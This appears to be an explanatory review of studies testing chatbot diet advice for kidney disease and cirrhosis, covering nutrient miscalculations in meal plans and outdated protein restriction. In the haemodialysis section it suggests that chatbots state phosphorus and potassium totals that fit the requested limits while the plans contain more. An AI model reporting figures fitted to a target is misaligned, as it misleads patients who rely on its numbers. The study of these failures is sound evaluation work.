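The evidence is stronger for the liver target than for protein restriction. MDRD found at best a small benefit from restriction, which would take years to matter, while muscle loss in advanced cirrhosis is associated with earlier death and can worsen encephalopathy within months. The liver target is therefore the better choice for most patients with decompensated cirrhosis and moderate CKD. Restriction is easier to justify for someone with well-compensated cirrhosis, good muscle and a GFR of 12 who is trying to put off dialysis. Starting dialysis largely removes the conflict, because the kidney target then rises to 1.0 to 1.2 g/kg, and the top of that range matches the lower liver target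 of 84 grams.

The stage of CKD may be wrong in a patient with cirrhosis. KDIGO rates every method of estimating GFR as having low accuracy in cirrhosis, including those that use cystatin C, and suggests measuring GFR directly when a treatment decision depends on it. Few patients will have had this measurement. Someone who gives a chatbot a GFR of 50 from a routine blood test may have a true GFR of 35, and neither could detect the error.

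Potassium is more dangerous for this patient than for someone with only one of the diseases, because spironolactone for the ascites and a low GFR both keep it in the body. A salt substitute can add more. A chatbot might also recommend 1.0 g/kg/day of protein as a compromise. For this patient that is 70 grams a day, which is less than any of the liver guidelines recommend and more than either kidney guideline recommends.

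## How accurate is chatbot dietary advice for kidney disease?

Chatbots usually get the general rules of a kidney diet right, such as whether to limit salt, but they do much worse with amounts. When researchers have looked up the foods in chatbot meal plans, the protein, potassium and phosphorus content has often differed widely from the figures the chatbot gave. For example, if a patient asks for a day's meals with no more than 850 mg of phosphorus, the chatbot may give a total of 840 mg for a plan that contains a good deal more.

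### Meal plans for patients on haemodialysis

In the most detailed test, Shi and colleagues asked four chatbots for meal plans for their 50 simulated haemodialysis patients between February and April 2025. The chatbots were ChatGPT (o3-mini), Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking Experimental and Llama 3.1. The researchers switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning where a chatbot offered them. They asked each chatbot once per patient, in a fresh session with no follow-up, which produced 200 plans.

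The questions contained far more detail than most patients could supply. One simulated patient was a 62-year-old man with a dry weight of 87 kg, diabetes, heart failure and $12.50 a day to spend on food. His question listed daily goals of 92 grams of protein and 2,150 kcal, and upper limits of 850 mg of phosphorus, 2,900 mg of potassium, 1,950 mg of sodium and 1,100 ml of fluid. It asked for a one-day plan with portion sizes and the nutrient content of every meal. The chatbots only had to choose foods that met these goals and limits and add up their nutrients, which they could do without knowing any dialysis guideline.

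Shi and colleagues checked each plan in two ways. First, they compared the totals stated in the plan with the patient's goals. Calories, protein and fibre passed if the stated total was within 10% of the goal, and phosphorus, potassium, sodium and calcium passed if the stated total was no more than 10% over the limit. Then they looked up the foods in American, British and Australian nutrient databases, and counted a stated total as accurate if it was within 10% of the database total. The table gives the share of each chatbot's plans that passed.

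| Chatbot | Phosphorus: stated total met limit | Phosphorus: stated total matched databases | Potassium: stated total met limit | Potassium: stated total matched databases | Protein: stated total met goal | Protein: stated total matched databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3-mini | 92% | 24% | 96% | 40% | 86% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 92% | 12% | 100% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12% | 100% | 8% | 62% | 50% |
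| Llama 3.1 | 70% | 6% | 76% | 20% | 70% | 28% |

Most of the phosphorus and potassium totals that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini stated for their diet plans were wrong. Nearly all the plans appeared safe by those totals, which met the patient's phosphorus limit at least 92% of the time and the potassium limit at least 96% of the time. Even ChatGPT, the most accurate of the four chatbots, gave a phosphorus total close to the database value in only about a quarter of its plans. Sodium totals were no better, with 8% to 24% close to the database value.

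All four chatbots also underestimated potassium and phosphorus on average, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. If the true phosphorus in a plan for the 62-year-old man is a third higher than stated, a plan that lists 840 mg contains about 1,120 mg. He has no easy way to find out, since American food labels don't have to list phosphorus. A careful patient could at least have rejected 30% of Llama's plans, because their stated phosphorus was already more than 10% over the limit.

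The published tables don't show how many plans would have taken a patient over the limit, because they compare the stated totals with the limits and with the databases, but not the database totals with the limits. A plan could understate its potassium by 20% and still be within a patient's limit. The 10% margin is also strict, and Shi and colleagues concede that its clinical meaning is unclear. However, many of the misses must have been large, because the average discrepancy was 36.8% for the four minerals, compared with 20.9% for calories, protein and fibre.

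Some of the mismatch may have come from how the reviewers checked the plans. They matched foods to database entries by name, so they had to guess when a plan listed a "Chinese bun" without specifying the filling. Seventy percent of Claude's plans and 52% of ChatGPT's contained a dish this vague. But vague dishes should lead to overestimates about as often as underestimates, so they don't easily explain why all four chatbots' estimates were too low for both potassium and phosphorus.

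The man's protein and phosphorus goals were also hard to meet together. His 92 grams of protein would normally come with about 1,200 mg of phosphorus, well over his limit of 850 mg. A dietitian might tell him that the two goals conflict and ask his doctor about phosphate binders. ChatGPT's stated totals met both goals in at least 78% of its plans, which is suspiciously good for such a difficult task. One plausible explanation is that a model given a limit tends to write a number that meets it.

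Only 24% of Gemini's plans and 30% of Claude's came within 10% of the calorie goal by their own stated totals, and most of the misses were too low. A dialysis patient who eats too few calories can lose muscle even on a plan with enough protein. Fluid matters at least as much to these patients, but the chatbots reported it so inconsistently that the researchers dropped it from the analysis, so nothing can be concluded about it.

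Three of the researchers, none of them a dietitian, also read the plans for faults that would make them hard to use. In 34% of ChatGPT's plans, they found something far outside normal practice, such as drinking "shots" of olive oil. Depending on the chatbot, 8% to 38% of plans included instructions too vague to follow, such as a homemade shepherd's pie with no recipe. Plans for patients who wanted a particular cuisine averaged 1 of these faults each, compared with 0.48 for the other plans. Standard diet leaflets serve these patients worst, so they may have the most reason to ask a chatbot.

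The same reviewers recorded no hallucinations in any of the 200 plans, which is odd given the table above. The paper defines hallucinations as "coherent but factually incorrect or illogical outputs", and a phosphorus total that is a third too low seems to fit that definition. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers were looking for claims that seemed wrong on reading, while the nutrient totals were analyzed separately. A phosphorus total of 840 mg looks reasonable until someone adds up the foods. A reader who saw only the hallucination rate would conclude that the plans had no factual errors, when most of their mineral totals were wrong.

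### When experts prefer the wrong plan

Shi and colleagues gave the chatbots every target, whereas the chatbots in *Benchmarking ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models for Personalized Stage-Specific Dietary Recommendations* (Kairat, Adilmetova and colleagues, 2025) had to work out the targets themselves. On 10 February 2025, Kairat's team queried GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 and Microsoft's Copilot 365 about five invented patients in Kazakhstan, one for each stage of CKD. Each patient's description included age, body mass index, food preferences and blood results. The team asked for a breakfast, lunch and dinner that suited the patient's stage and used foods common in Central Asia.

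Three physicians who specialise in CKD scored the meals from 1 to 5 for personalization, consistency with guidelines, and practicality. Gemini had the highest average on all three, between 3.84 and 3.91. GPT-4 scored about 3.7 and Copilot between 3.4 and 3.7. The researchers then used American food data and kidney diet references to calculate what the plans for the stage 3 patient contained, and separately asked GPT-4 to estimate it. This patient's protein target was 50 to 66 grams a day.

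| Diet for the stage 3 patient | Protein, calculated by the researchers | Protein, estimated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing diet | 95 g | 89 g |
| GPT-4's plan | 54 g | 83 g |
| Gemini's plan | 102 g | 58 g |
| Copilot's plan | 96 g | 87 g |

Only GPT-4's plan met the protein target. The chatbot that the physicians rated highest wrote the plan with the most protein, 102 grams, which exceeded the top of the target range by more than half. The patient would have been slightly better off keeping the existing diet than following that plan.

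Asking GPT-4 to check the plans would have made things worse. It estimated 58 grams for Gemini's plan, the exact middle of the target range, and 83 grams for its own. A patient who relied on those estimates would have rejected GPT-4's plan, the only one that met the target, and chosen Gemini's, which was furthest above it.

The physicians may have missed the protein because they scored breakfast, lunch and dinner separately, which makes a daily total hard to see. Their scores were also a weak measure. Every score was a 3 or a 4, so they were effectively using a two-point scale, and they barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.22 for personalization, 0.11 for consistency with guidelines and −0.20 (worse than chance) for practicality.

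The scores cover five patients, but the detailed nutrient analysis covers only one, and the researchers asked each chatbot only once per patient. The researchers may also have miscalculated the nutrients in Gemini's plan, because they found only 681 mg of phosphorus in it, about half of what a mixed diet with 102 grams of protein would contain. These limits make the study poor evidence that Gemini writes worse kidney diets than GPT-4, though it is still good evidence that experts can approve a plan without noticing how much protein is in it.

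GPT-4's estimates of minerals were wrong in the opposite direction from those in the haemodialysis test. It overestimated phosphorus in all four diets, by 21% to 46%, and potassium in three of them, by about 60% or more. It underestimated sodium in three of the four, including by 76% in Gemini's plan. The two studies used different models and set different tasks. GPT-4 was estimating the contents of finished plans, while the chatbots in the haemodialysis test were writing plans to fit a limit. The opposite errors would be consistent with models adjusting their numbers to fit the limit, but neither study tested this. Whatever the cause, a patient can't correct for these errors by adding a fixed margin to the chatbot's figures.

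Another study found a similar mismatch between experts' ratings and nutrient content. Aydın Çil, Karataş and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated renal diets by different large language models*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini for diets for haemodialysis and for CKD stages 3 to 5, in Turkish and in English. Five experts rated Gemini's English plans the most accurate, with a median score of 4, but those plans also had the fewest calories, an average of 859 kcal a day. KDOQI's protein targets assume that a 70 kg patient eats about 2,100 kcal a day, so a patient who followed one of these plans for weeks would be close to starvation. Even the plans with the most calories, Copilot's in English, averaged only 1,496 kcal. Some plans also exceeded safe limits for potassium.

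The language of the question affected the results, but not consistently. ChatGPT's Turkish plans had the lowest median accuracy score (0), but Copilot's Turkish plans came closest to the guidelines on sodium and phosphorus. Results from tests in English therefore may not hold for patients who ask in another language.

Translation seems to be a smaller problem than nutrient content. In the earlier *Application of ChatGPT to Support Nutritional Recommendations for Dialysis Patients*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write daily meal plans for virtual dialysis patients. Native speakers rated its translations of the recipes as reliable, according to Healio's *ChatGPT-4 shows utility in creating personalized meal plans for patients on dialysis* (2024). But its nutrient estimates were erratic, and Kairat and colleagues report that it underestimated protein, fat and sodium. A good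 translation may make a wrong sodium figure more convincing.

A nutrient table also doesn't show whether the recommended foods are available locally. In Kazakhstan, all three chatbots recommended brown rice, which people there rarely buy. Copilot and Gemini suggested quinoa and tofu, and Gemini and GPT-4 suggested almond milk and low-phosphorus milk alternatives, which are expensive and hard to find. If a patient replaces the almond milk with ordinary milk, the nutrient table no longer describes their diet.

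### Protein advice for a patient with diabetes, obesity and CKD

In November 2023, Ponzo, Goitre and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions like those a patient might type, such as "I have chronic kidney disease, what should I eat?" (*Is ChatGPT an Effective Tool for Providing Dietary Advice?*, 2024). They tried three wordings for each of several diseases, asked each version three times, and kept the most complete answer, so their results are a best case.

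For CKD alone, ChatGPT's answer was reasonable but lacked detail. Dietitians compared it with the guidelines and judged seven of its ten pieces of advice appropriate. Two were general healthy-eating advice, and one matched the guidelines only in part because it recommended limiting protein according to the stage of CKD without giving an amount for any stage. None contradicted the guidelines.

The answer got worse when the researchers described a patient with type 2 diabetes, obesity and CKD. ChatGPT advised the patient to "prioritize lean proteins" to support muscle, and a few lines later to moderate protein because of the kidneys. A patient could follow both by eating less protein and choosing lean sources, but the answer didn't explain this, and a patient could easily take the first piece of advice as permission to eat more chicken. The rest was standard diabetes advice. It recommended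 nuts, legumes and avocados, told the patient to drink adequate water for the kidneys, and didn't mention potassium or phosphorus. When the researchers added the stage of CKD, ChatGPT gave a separate list for each of the three diseases, which the patient would have to combine.

Saeed, Amanat and Ali (2026), in *Evaluating the appropriateness of ChatGPT in providing dietary advice*, repeated the test with ChatGPT 5 in December 2025. Two dietitians and a third reviewer assessed the answers. The answer for the patient with all three diseases began with an explanation that advice for one disease can conflict with advice for another. Whole grains and beans, for example, suit many people with diabetes but can contain too much potassium or phosphorus for some people with CKD. The answer covered both minerals, included a warning that advanced CKD may require a fluid limit, and no longer gave contradictory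 advice on protein.

ChatGPT's answer still gave no amounts. Its only advice on protein was that a doctor "may recommend a moderate or reduced protein intake", depending on the stage of CKD. This is correct before dialysis but wrong once dialysis starts, because the protein target rises. ChatGPT didn't mention dialysis or ask whether the patient was on it. A reviewer using a guideline for pre-dialysis CKD would be unlikely to notice the omission.

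On CKD alone, ChatGPT 5 did better than the older model when both are scored the same way. Both papers report that 70% of the advice was appropriate, but these figures are not comparable because Ponzo and colleagues left missing recommendations out of the total, while Saeed and colleagues included them. If both had included them, the older model would have scored 7 out of 12 (58%) and the newer one 14 out of 20 (70%). If both had left them out, the older model would have scored 70% and the newer one 100%.

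CKD nonetheless had the lowest score of any disease in the newer test, and the third reviewer rated the advice "inappropriate" overall. It omitted six recommendations, including ranges for potassium and phosphorus. A few of the six are debatable. The reviewer wanted ChatGPT to tell patients to avoid leafy green vegetables, which is hard to reconcile with KDIGO's advice on plant foods. The reviewer also expected an intake range for salt substitutes, but a warning that these can be deadly in advanced CKD would have been more useful.

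Patients with diabetes who ask a chatbot for a diet may not mention kidney damage because they don't know they have it. Diabetes is one of the main causes of chronic kidney disease, which rarely causes symptoms early on. *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools* (Karakas, Calik and colleagues, 2026) compared three-day, 1,800 kcal diets for type 2 diabetes from six models with a dietitian's diet. None of the test cases had kidney disease.

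The dietitian's diet contained 81 grams of protein a day. Four of the six models exceeded this on average: Claude Sonnet 4.5 (112 grams), ChatGPT-5 Instant (103), Gemini 2.5 Flash (99) and ChatGPT-5 Thinking (92). Only the differences for ChatGPT-5 Instant and ChatGPT-5 Thinking were statistically significant, but with three days per model, even large differences can miss significance. ChatGPT-5 Auto and Gemini 2.5 Pro were slightly below the dietitian's figure, at 80 and 78 grams.

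For a 70 kg patient with CKD at risk of progressing, KDIGO's upper limit is 91 grams of protein a day. The average diet from each of the four high-protein models exceeds that limit. The dietitian's diet does not, but it is still well above KDIGO's usual target of 56 grams. Karakas and colleagues warn that the variation between models could be considerably riskier for patients with diabetic kidney disease. That seems right, and the danger is greatest for people with undiagnosed kidney disease. Every model produced its diet without any follow-up questions about the patient.

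The researchers also asked for vitamin and mineral values. Most of the models gave only a target or an average for a few of them, typically sodium and calcium. None calculated values for each day, so a patient could not have checked how much potassium a particular dinner contained.

### Sorting foods by potassium

A simpler use of a chatbot is to ask whether a particular food is allowed. Qarajeh, Tangpanithandee and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *AI-Powered Renal Diet Support*, using 240 foods from the Mayo Clinic's handbook on kidney diets. In April 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly sorted 66% of 149 foods into high or low potassium. In August 2023, GPT-4 and Bing Chat each sorted 81% correctly, and Google's Bard sorted 79% correctly.

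Those totals don't show how risky the mistakes were. GPT-4 called one of the 81 high-potassium foods low, while Bing Chat called 15 of them low. In nearly all of its mistakes, GPT-4 called a harmless food high. A dialysis patient would have been much safer with GPT-4, even though the two had the same overall score. Bard's score of 100% on phosphorus means even less, because all 91 foods in that part of the test were high in phosphorus, and a program that always answered "high" would have got the same score.

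Erring on the side of caution may also explain why high blood potassium became less common among haemodialysis patients who received dietary education from a GPT-based tool, even though the tool classified only 65% of foods correctly. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Support Dietetic Practice*, a 2025 review by Ngo, Mekhail and colleagues, describes this 2024 study by Jin and colleagues. The proportion of patients with high potassium fell from 39.8% to 25%, and patients who followed the tool's recommendations had lower average potassium than with conventional advice (4.57 compared with 4.84 mmol/L).

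The tool recognised 85% of the high-potassium foods but only 48% of the low-potassium ones. Patients who followed it would have avoided most of the dangerous foods and many safe ones, which would have lowered their potassium but may have made their diet poorer. Patients who follow a tool's advice may also be the ones who would have followed a dietitian's. Still, this is rare evidence from patients' blood tests, and it suggests that a tool can help despite many mistakes if most of them are in the safe direction.

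The underestimates in the haemodialysis meal plans are therefore more worrying than their error rate alone suggests. A patient wrongly told that apples are high in potassium only avoids apples unnecessarily, whereas a patient who follows a meal plan that understates the day's potassium will eat more potassium than they realise.

### Tests of newer models

Published tests lag well behind the chatbots that patients use. The newest models in kidney-diet studies appear to be ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both released in 2025, and even recent papers often start from much older models. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients* (2026), a randomized trial of a chatbot for patients with CKD, began by having 15 clinicians rate ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Korean model CLOVA X. The questions were unusually realistic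 because 60 of them came from an online community of kidney patients, while most other studies have used questions that clinicians invented.

The 2025 models did well on questions that don't require exact amounts. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* (Shah, Wells-Gatnik et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 25 questions about intermittent fasting in CKD, and repeated the questions at least a day later. Fasting can break down muscle, disturb potassium and sodium levels, and cause low blood sugar in patients on some diabetes drugs. Two kidney specialists scored each answer from 0 to 2. Both chatbots scored 42 out of 50 in the first round. In the second, ChatGPT-5 scored 46 and Claude scored 44. The specialists judged none of the answers dangerous.

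Both chatbots got full marks on low blood sugar, electrolytes and blood pressure. They were less reliable on topics specific to patients with kidney disease. Claude got half marks in both rounds for its advice on dialysis and on how fasting affects medicines. Both chatbots got half marks on the stages of chronic kidney disease in the first round and full marks in the second, so the quality of their answers depended partly on when they were asked.

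These scores are consistent with the poor results on meal plans. In this test, the chatbots recommended seeing a doctor in around 90% of answers and avoided prescribing a fasting schedule, and the researchers counted both as good practice. An answer without numbers can't get them wrong, which is largely why ChatGPT 5's advice to the patient with diabetes, obesity and CKD was also safe. But a patient needs amounts to cook dinner, so a meal plan has to include them.

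The closest evidence on whether newer models handle amounts better comes from a different disease, phenylketonuria. People with it can't properly break down phenylalanine, a building block of protein, so they must eat a precisely measured amount of it. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 on eight simulated patients between 8 and 10 February 2026. For each patient, each model wrote one plan from a brief request and one from a detailed clinical request, for a total of 48 plans.

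After correction for multiple comparisons, the models' nutrient estimates did not differ significantly, on average, from the values researchers calculated with nutrition software. That looks better than the consistent underestimates in the haemodialysis test, but the study had so few plans that it could have missed a moderate bias. Individual plans varied a lot, and 75% provided less phenylalanine than prescribed. Dietitians preferred the plans that came from detailed requests, which few patients would know how to write.

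The latest chatbots probably make fewer plain arithmetic mistakes than those of early 2025, and a kidney-diet test might well show a large improvement. But the test would need to check individual plans as well as averages. If a chatbot overstates the potassium in one plan by 800 mg and understates it in another by the same amount, its average error is zero, but a patient who follows the second plan still gets 800 mg more than expected.

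## How accurate is chatbot dietary advice for cirrhosis?

Chatbots now state the main rules of a cirrhosis diet almost perfectly, at least when users ask for each rule in a detailed question. They are weakest on protein for patients recovering from hepatic encephalopathy. In a test in May 2026, one of four chatbots wrongly restricted protein in 11 of its 12 answers for these patients. Guidelines dropped that restriction years ago, but many doctors still recommend it, so a chatbot's wrong advice can match what the patient's own doctor says.

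### How protein restriction became standard

Doctors restricted protein in encephalopathy for decades, largely because of what they had seen in a few unusual patients. Reports that restriction helped date back to the late nineteenth century, according to *Protein restriction in hepatic encephalopathy is appropriate for selected patients*. The modern advice to restrict protein is often traced to five patients with cirrhosis and encephalopathy whom Sherlock and colleagues described in 1954. *Restricting Protein Intake not Beneficial* (2012), a letter in a German medical journal, notes that four of the five had a clot in the portal vein, which forces blood from the gut to bypass the liver. Two were taking ammonium chloride, a diuretic that is itself a source of ammonia.

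Eating very little protein helped patients whose surgery had sent blood from the gut past the liver. In *Dietary protein intakes in patients with hepatic encephalopathy and cirrhosis*, Heyman, Whitfield and colleagues (2006) write that the diet spread to other patients in the 1970s and 1980s. For this, they cite the 1989 edition of Sherlock's own textbook, which allowed at most 40 grams of protein a day, less than half of what a 70 kg patient is now advised to eat. Most people with cirrhosis have no large bypass around the liver, so the diet was wrong for nearly all the other patients who were given it.

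ESPEN reversed the advice in 1997 but kept an exception for patients who could not tolerate protein from food. *Nutrition Assessment and Management in Patients with Cirrhosis and Cognitive Impairment* describes ESPEN's suggestion for these patients, which was 0.5 g/kg/day of ordinary protein and branched-chain amino acids for the rest. The body breaks down these amino acids mainly in muscle.

Practice changed slowly after the 1997 guideline. A year later, 58% of British dietitians in one survey still restricted protein in encephalopathy. Heyman's team later put similar questions to dietitians in Australian teaching hospitals, and 18 of the 28 who replied thought 0.8 g/kg/day or less was appropriate. Four of them kept patients on the restricted diet indefinitely. Eighteen of the dietitians had been asked, mostly by medical staff, to restrict protein in patients who had cirrhosis but no encephalopathy.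 By then, the 2004 trial by Córdoba and colleagues had found no benefit from withholding protein, even during an acute episode.

The current American guideline grades its protein target and its advice against restricting protein separately. In *ACG Clinical Guideline*, Bajaj, Jakab and colleagues (2026) strongly recommend 1.2 to 1.5 g/kg/day of protein for outpatients with encephalopathy, based on evidence of moderate certainty. Their advice against restricting protein is only conditional, meaning that some patients might reasonably choose otherwise, and is based on evidence of very low certainty. *From Confusion to Clarity*, a shorter summary also from the ACG, calls restriction "explicitly discouraged" and gives no grade.

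The remaining dispute is about short periods of protein restriction in very ill patients. *Role of Nutrition in the Management of Hepatic Encephalopathy* allows a brief reduction for the few patients who are severely intolerant of protein, particularly those in the two deepest grades of encephalopathy. *Protein restriction in hepatic encephalopathy is appropriate for selected patients* estimates that about a third of patients with encephalopathy may need a short course. Bajaj and colleagues instead advise up to 2 g/kg/day of protein for the critically ill, though this is expert opinion without a formal grade. Hardly anyone still defends long-term restriction at home, which is the advice a patient is most likely to act on after asking a chatbot.

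### From the first ChatGPT to May 2026

The first large test of a chatbot on cirrhosis, *Assessing the performance of ChatGPT in answering questions regarding cirrhosis* (Yeo, Samaan and colleagues, 2023), is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers asked the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT 91 questions about cirrhosis and 73 about liver cancer, taken from professional societies and from patient groups on Facebook. Liver specialists judged 79.1% of the cirrhosis answers correct, but only 47.3% comprehensive. ChatGPT often gave wrong cut-offs and treatment durations or omitted them. It also wrote that diet might shrink a liver tumour, for which there is no strong evidence.

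Yeo's two reviewers also disagreed on whether the answer was correct or partly wrong for 19% of the cirrhosis questions, and a third specialist had to decide. This disagreement makes the 79.1% score less reliable.

Liu and colleagues reduced that problem by writing detailed marking rules. An answer got credit for protein only if it gave a target of about 1.2 to 1.5 g/kg/day, or the equivalent in grams for the patient's weight, so "adequate protein" scored zero. Their three reviewers agreed almost completely on the overall score, with an intraclass correlation of 0.944, where 1 is perfect agreement.

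The team invented 36 patients. Twelve had compensated cirrhosis, 12 had ascites, and 12 had recovered from an episode of encephalopathy and were stable. Each description gave the patient's age, sex, height, weight, cause of cirrhosis and any complications. Between 1 and 7 May 2026, the researchers submitted every case once to each of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, using free accounts on the ordinary websites, and collected 144 answers. They switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning where a site offered them. They could not determine which model each website was running, so the results apply to the websites as they were that week.

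A surgeon, a registered dietitian and an internist marked the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Each scored the answers on a seven-item checklist specific to the patient's condition. For ascites, the items included limiting sodium and warning about hidden sources of it. The reviewers also looked for six kinds of major error, such as unnecessary protein restriction or a fluid limit without a reason, and judged whether following the answer could plausibly harm the patient. They settled disagreements about errors and harm by majority.

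| Chatbot | Average checklist score, all 36 cases (out of 7) | Average score, encephalopathy recovery (out of 7) | Answers with a major error, all 36 cases | Answers with a major error, encephalopathy recovery (out of 12) | Answers flagged as potentially harmful, all 36 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 6.97 | 6.92 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 6.94 | 6.92 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
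| Qwen | 6.44 | 5.36 | 11 | 11 | 8 |

The chatbots performed almost identically on compensated cirrhosis and ascites. By majority vote, all 96 answers met every item on their checklists, including advice to eat a late-evening snack, which patients would be unlikely to think of on their own. The only major error was in a DeepSeek answer that told a patient with ascites to limit fluid without giving a reason, such as low blood sodium.

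The other 16 answers with a major error were all for patients recovering from encephalopathy, and 13 involved inappropriate protein restriction. Qwen wrote 11 of the 13, and DeepSeek and Claude wrote one each. None of Qwen's 12 answers for these patients explicitly rejected routine restriction, and only four gave an adequate protein target.

Some of the errors were routine protein targets below 1.2 g/kg/day, and others were instructions to cut protein temporarily if symptoms returned. Four of Qwen's 12 answers gave an adequate target, but 11 restricted protein in some way, so at least three must have done both. A patient who followed one of those answers would eat enough protein until the first sign of confusion and then wrongly cut back.

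Qwen's average score for these patients was still 5.36 out of 7, or 77%, because its advice on small meals, fasting, late snacks, muscle loss and protein sources was right every time. Its bad advice was on the one matter that could hurt the patient most, but the average alone would have made it look only slightly weaker than its rivals. Qwen also wrote longer answers on average than Claude or DeepSeek, and its longer answers tended to score lower.

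### Why 17 errors led to only 11 warnings of harm

The reviewers found a major error in 17 answers but judged only 11 potentially harmful, because they used different criteria for each. An answer contained a major error if it matched one of the six descriptions in the marking rules. It was potentially harmful only if it explicitly recommended something that, if followed without professional correction, could plausibly cause clinically relevant harm, such as dehydration, delayed medical care, or worse malnutrition or encephalopathy.

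According to the published counts, the reviewers flagged 10 of the 13 answers that restricted protein. The three they didn't flag were all from Qwen. Four other answers had a fluid restriction as their only major error, and the reviewers flagged only the one for the patient with ascites. The other three, two from DeepSeek and one from Claude, were for patients recovering from encephalopathy.

Those three are hard to dismiss as harmless, because dehydration is a well-known trigger of encephalopathy and Liu and colleagues list it among the harms that reviewers should flag. The wording may have been mild, or nearly a majority of the reviewers may have flagged them. The reviewers were unanimous on harm for 93.8% of the 144 answers, so they disagreed on about nine, compared with only about three when deciding whether an answer restricted protein. This suggests that experts find it easier to recognise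 an error than to agree on what it would do to a patient.

The protein errors also varied in seriousness. The average patient in the encephalopathy group weighed 66 kg and needed at least 79 grams of protein a day. A target of 1.1 g/kg/day would fall about 7 grams short, roughly the protein in one egg, while a target of 0.6 g/kg/day would fall about 40 grams short, but both would count as the same major error.

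Restricting protein temporarily is also less clearly a mistake than keeping it low permanently, since some specialists have defended temporary restriction for the sickest patients, though they had supervised patients in mind. When confusion returns at home, the cause may be bleeding, an infection or a problem with a sedative, and Bajaj and colleagues want doctors to check for all of these. A patient who eats less meat and waits could delay those checks by a day or two, which may well be more dangerous than the missing protein.

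### Would patients get the same answers?

Patients would probably get worse answers than the ones Liu and colleagues collected, because the researchers' question asked for much of what was on the checklist. It told each chatbot to act as a physician specialising in clinical nutrition, then asked for overall principles, daily protein intake, meal frequency, recommended and restricted foods, and anything else relevant to the case. No answer left out protein guidance entirely, which was one of the six errors, but that is a weak result because the question asked for a protein intake. ChatGPT 5 gave no amounts when Saeed and colleagues asked it about diet and kidney disease in a patient's words.

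Liu and colleagues did not test questions like the one a patient's wife might type, "My husband was confused from his liver, should he stop eating meat?" Her question leaves out his weight and the word "encephalopathy", and it hints at the wrong answer. The researchers also asked each question only once, without follow-up, although a real user could ask how many grams of protein he needs or dispute the answer.

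Testing only in English matters most for Qwen, because many of its users write in Chinese and its answers in Chinese could be better or worse. Language seems unlikely to fully explain Qwen's results, since DeepSeek is also Chinese and restricted protein in only one of its 12 answers for the same patients. The table does not establish a lasting ranking. ChatGPT made no errors in its 12 answers on encephalopathy, but that result is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24%.

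The 12 cases were also variations on one situation, with different ages, weights and causes of cirrhosis, so Qwen's 11 failures are more like one mistake repeated 11 times. They are quite solid evidence that Qwen makes this mistake, but they give little idea of how it would do with other cases, such as a patient who has both encephalopathy and kidney disease.

A smaller concern about the marking is that the reviewers had helped design the cases, and the team refined its scoring definitions after collecting the answers. The team finalized the definitions before the final blind marking, which limits the problem. Marking by a second team using the same rules would resolve the concern.

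The reviewers found suitable examples of foods or meals in all 144 answers. The biggest gap is that they did not check whether a day of those meals would supply the stated protein. In kidney disease, chatbots have often stated the right total above a menu that contained a quite different amount, and the same could easily be true here.

### What doctors recommend

Qwen's mistake is common among doctors. In *Dietary recommendations for patients with chronic liver diseases*, Fouad, Mostafa and colleagues (2026) surveyed physicians at Egyptian universities and hospitals. Of the 124 who completed the questionnaire, 109 chose partial protein restriction for hepatic encephalopathy and only three chose no restriction. Hepatologists chose partial restriction about as often (88.0% of 75) as other doctors did (87.8% of 49).

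Fouad and colleagues suggest that the belief persists because restriction was a main treatment for more than fifty years. This is plausible and fits the slow change among British and Australian dietitians. Their paper's title calls for more awareness among doctors who are not hepatologists. That is reasonable for other topics, such as compensated cirrhosis, where 83% of the hepatologists would restrict nothing, compared with 47% of the others. But on encephalopathy, the hepatologists need the same correction as everyone else.

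The 88% may overstate how many of these doctors would put a patient on a low-protein diet. The questionnaire offered "partial restriction" without an amount or a duration, and none of the choices gave a target in grams. A doctor who would tell a patient to avoid very large helpings of meat for two days might have chosen the same answer as one who would prescribe 40 grams of protein a day for life. The question was also about encephalopathy in general, whereas Liu's patients had recovered. About a third of the 362 invited doctors completed the survey, all in one country.

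Indian specialists gave rather different answers to a question that did include amounts. Padaki, Vinayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional Management in Cirrhosis and Hepatic Encephalopathy*, polled gastroenterologists at advisory meetings between September 2024 and May 2025. For patients with encephalopathy, about 56% would keep protein at 1.2 to 1.5 g/kg/day and add branched-chain amino acids, about 23% would restrict it to less than 1 g/kg/day, and 7% would have the patient avoid it completely. The roughly 40 respondents to this question were invited experts, and two of the paper's eight authors work for a company that sells nutritional products, so the poll probably makes Indian practice look better than it is. Even so, nearly a third of the panel would restrict or exclude protein.

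### What a chatbot's answers should be compared with

These surveys affect how to interpret almost any test in which doctors mark chatbots' answers. If three of Fouad's respondents were picked at random to judge an answer about encephalopathy without a marking key, the chance that at least two of them would favour restriction is about 96%. Such a panel would probably pass Qwen's answers and might fail ChatGPT's. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the number in the marking rules, so the result did not depend on what a reviewer had learned in medical school.

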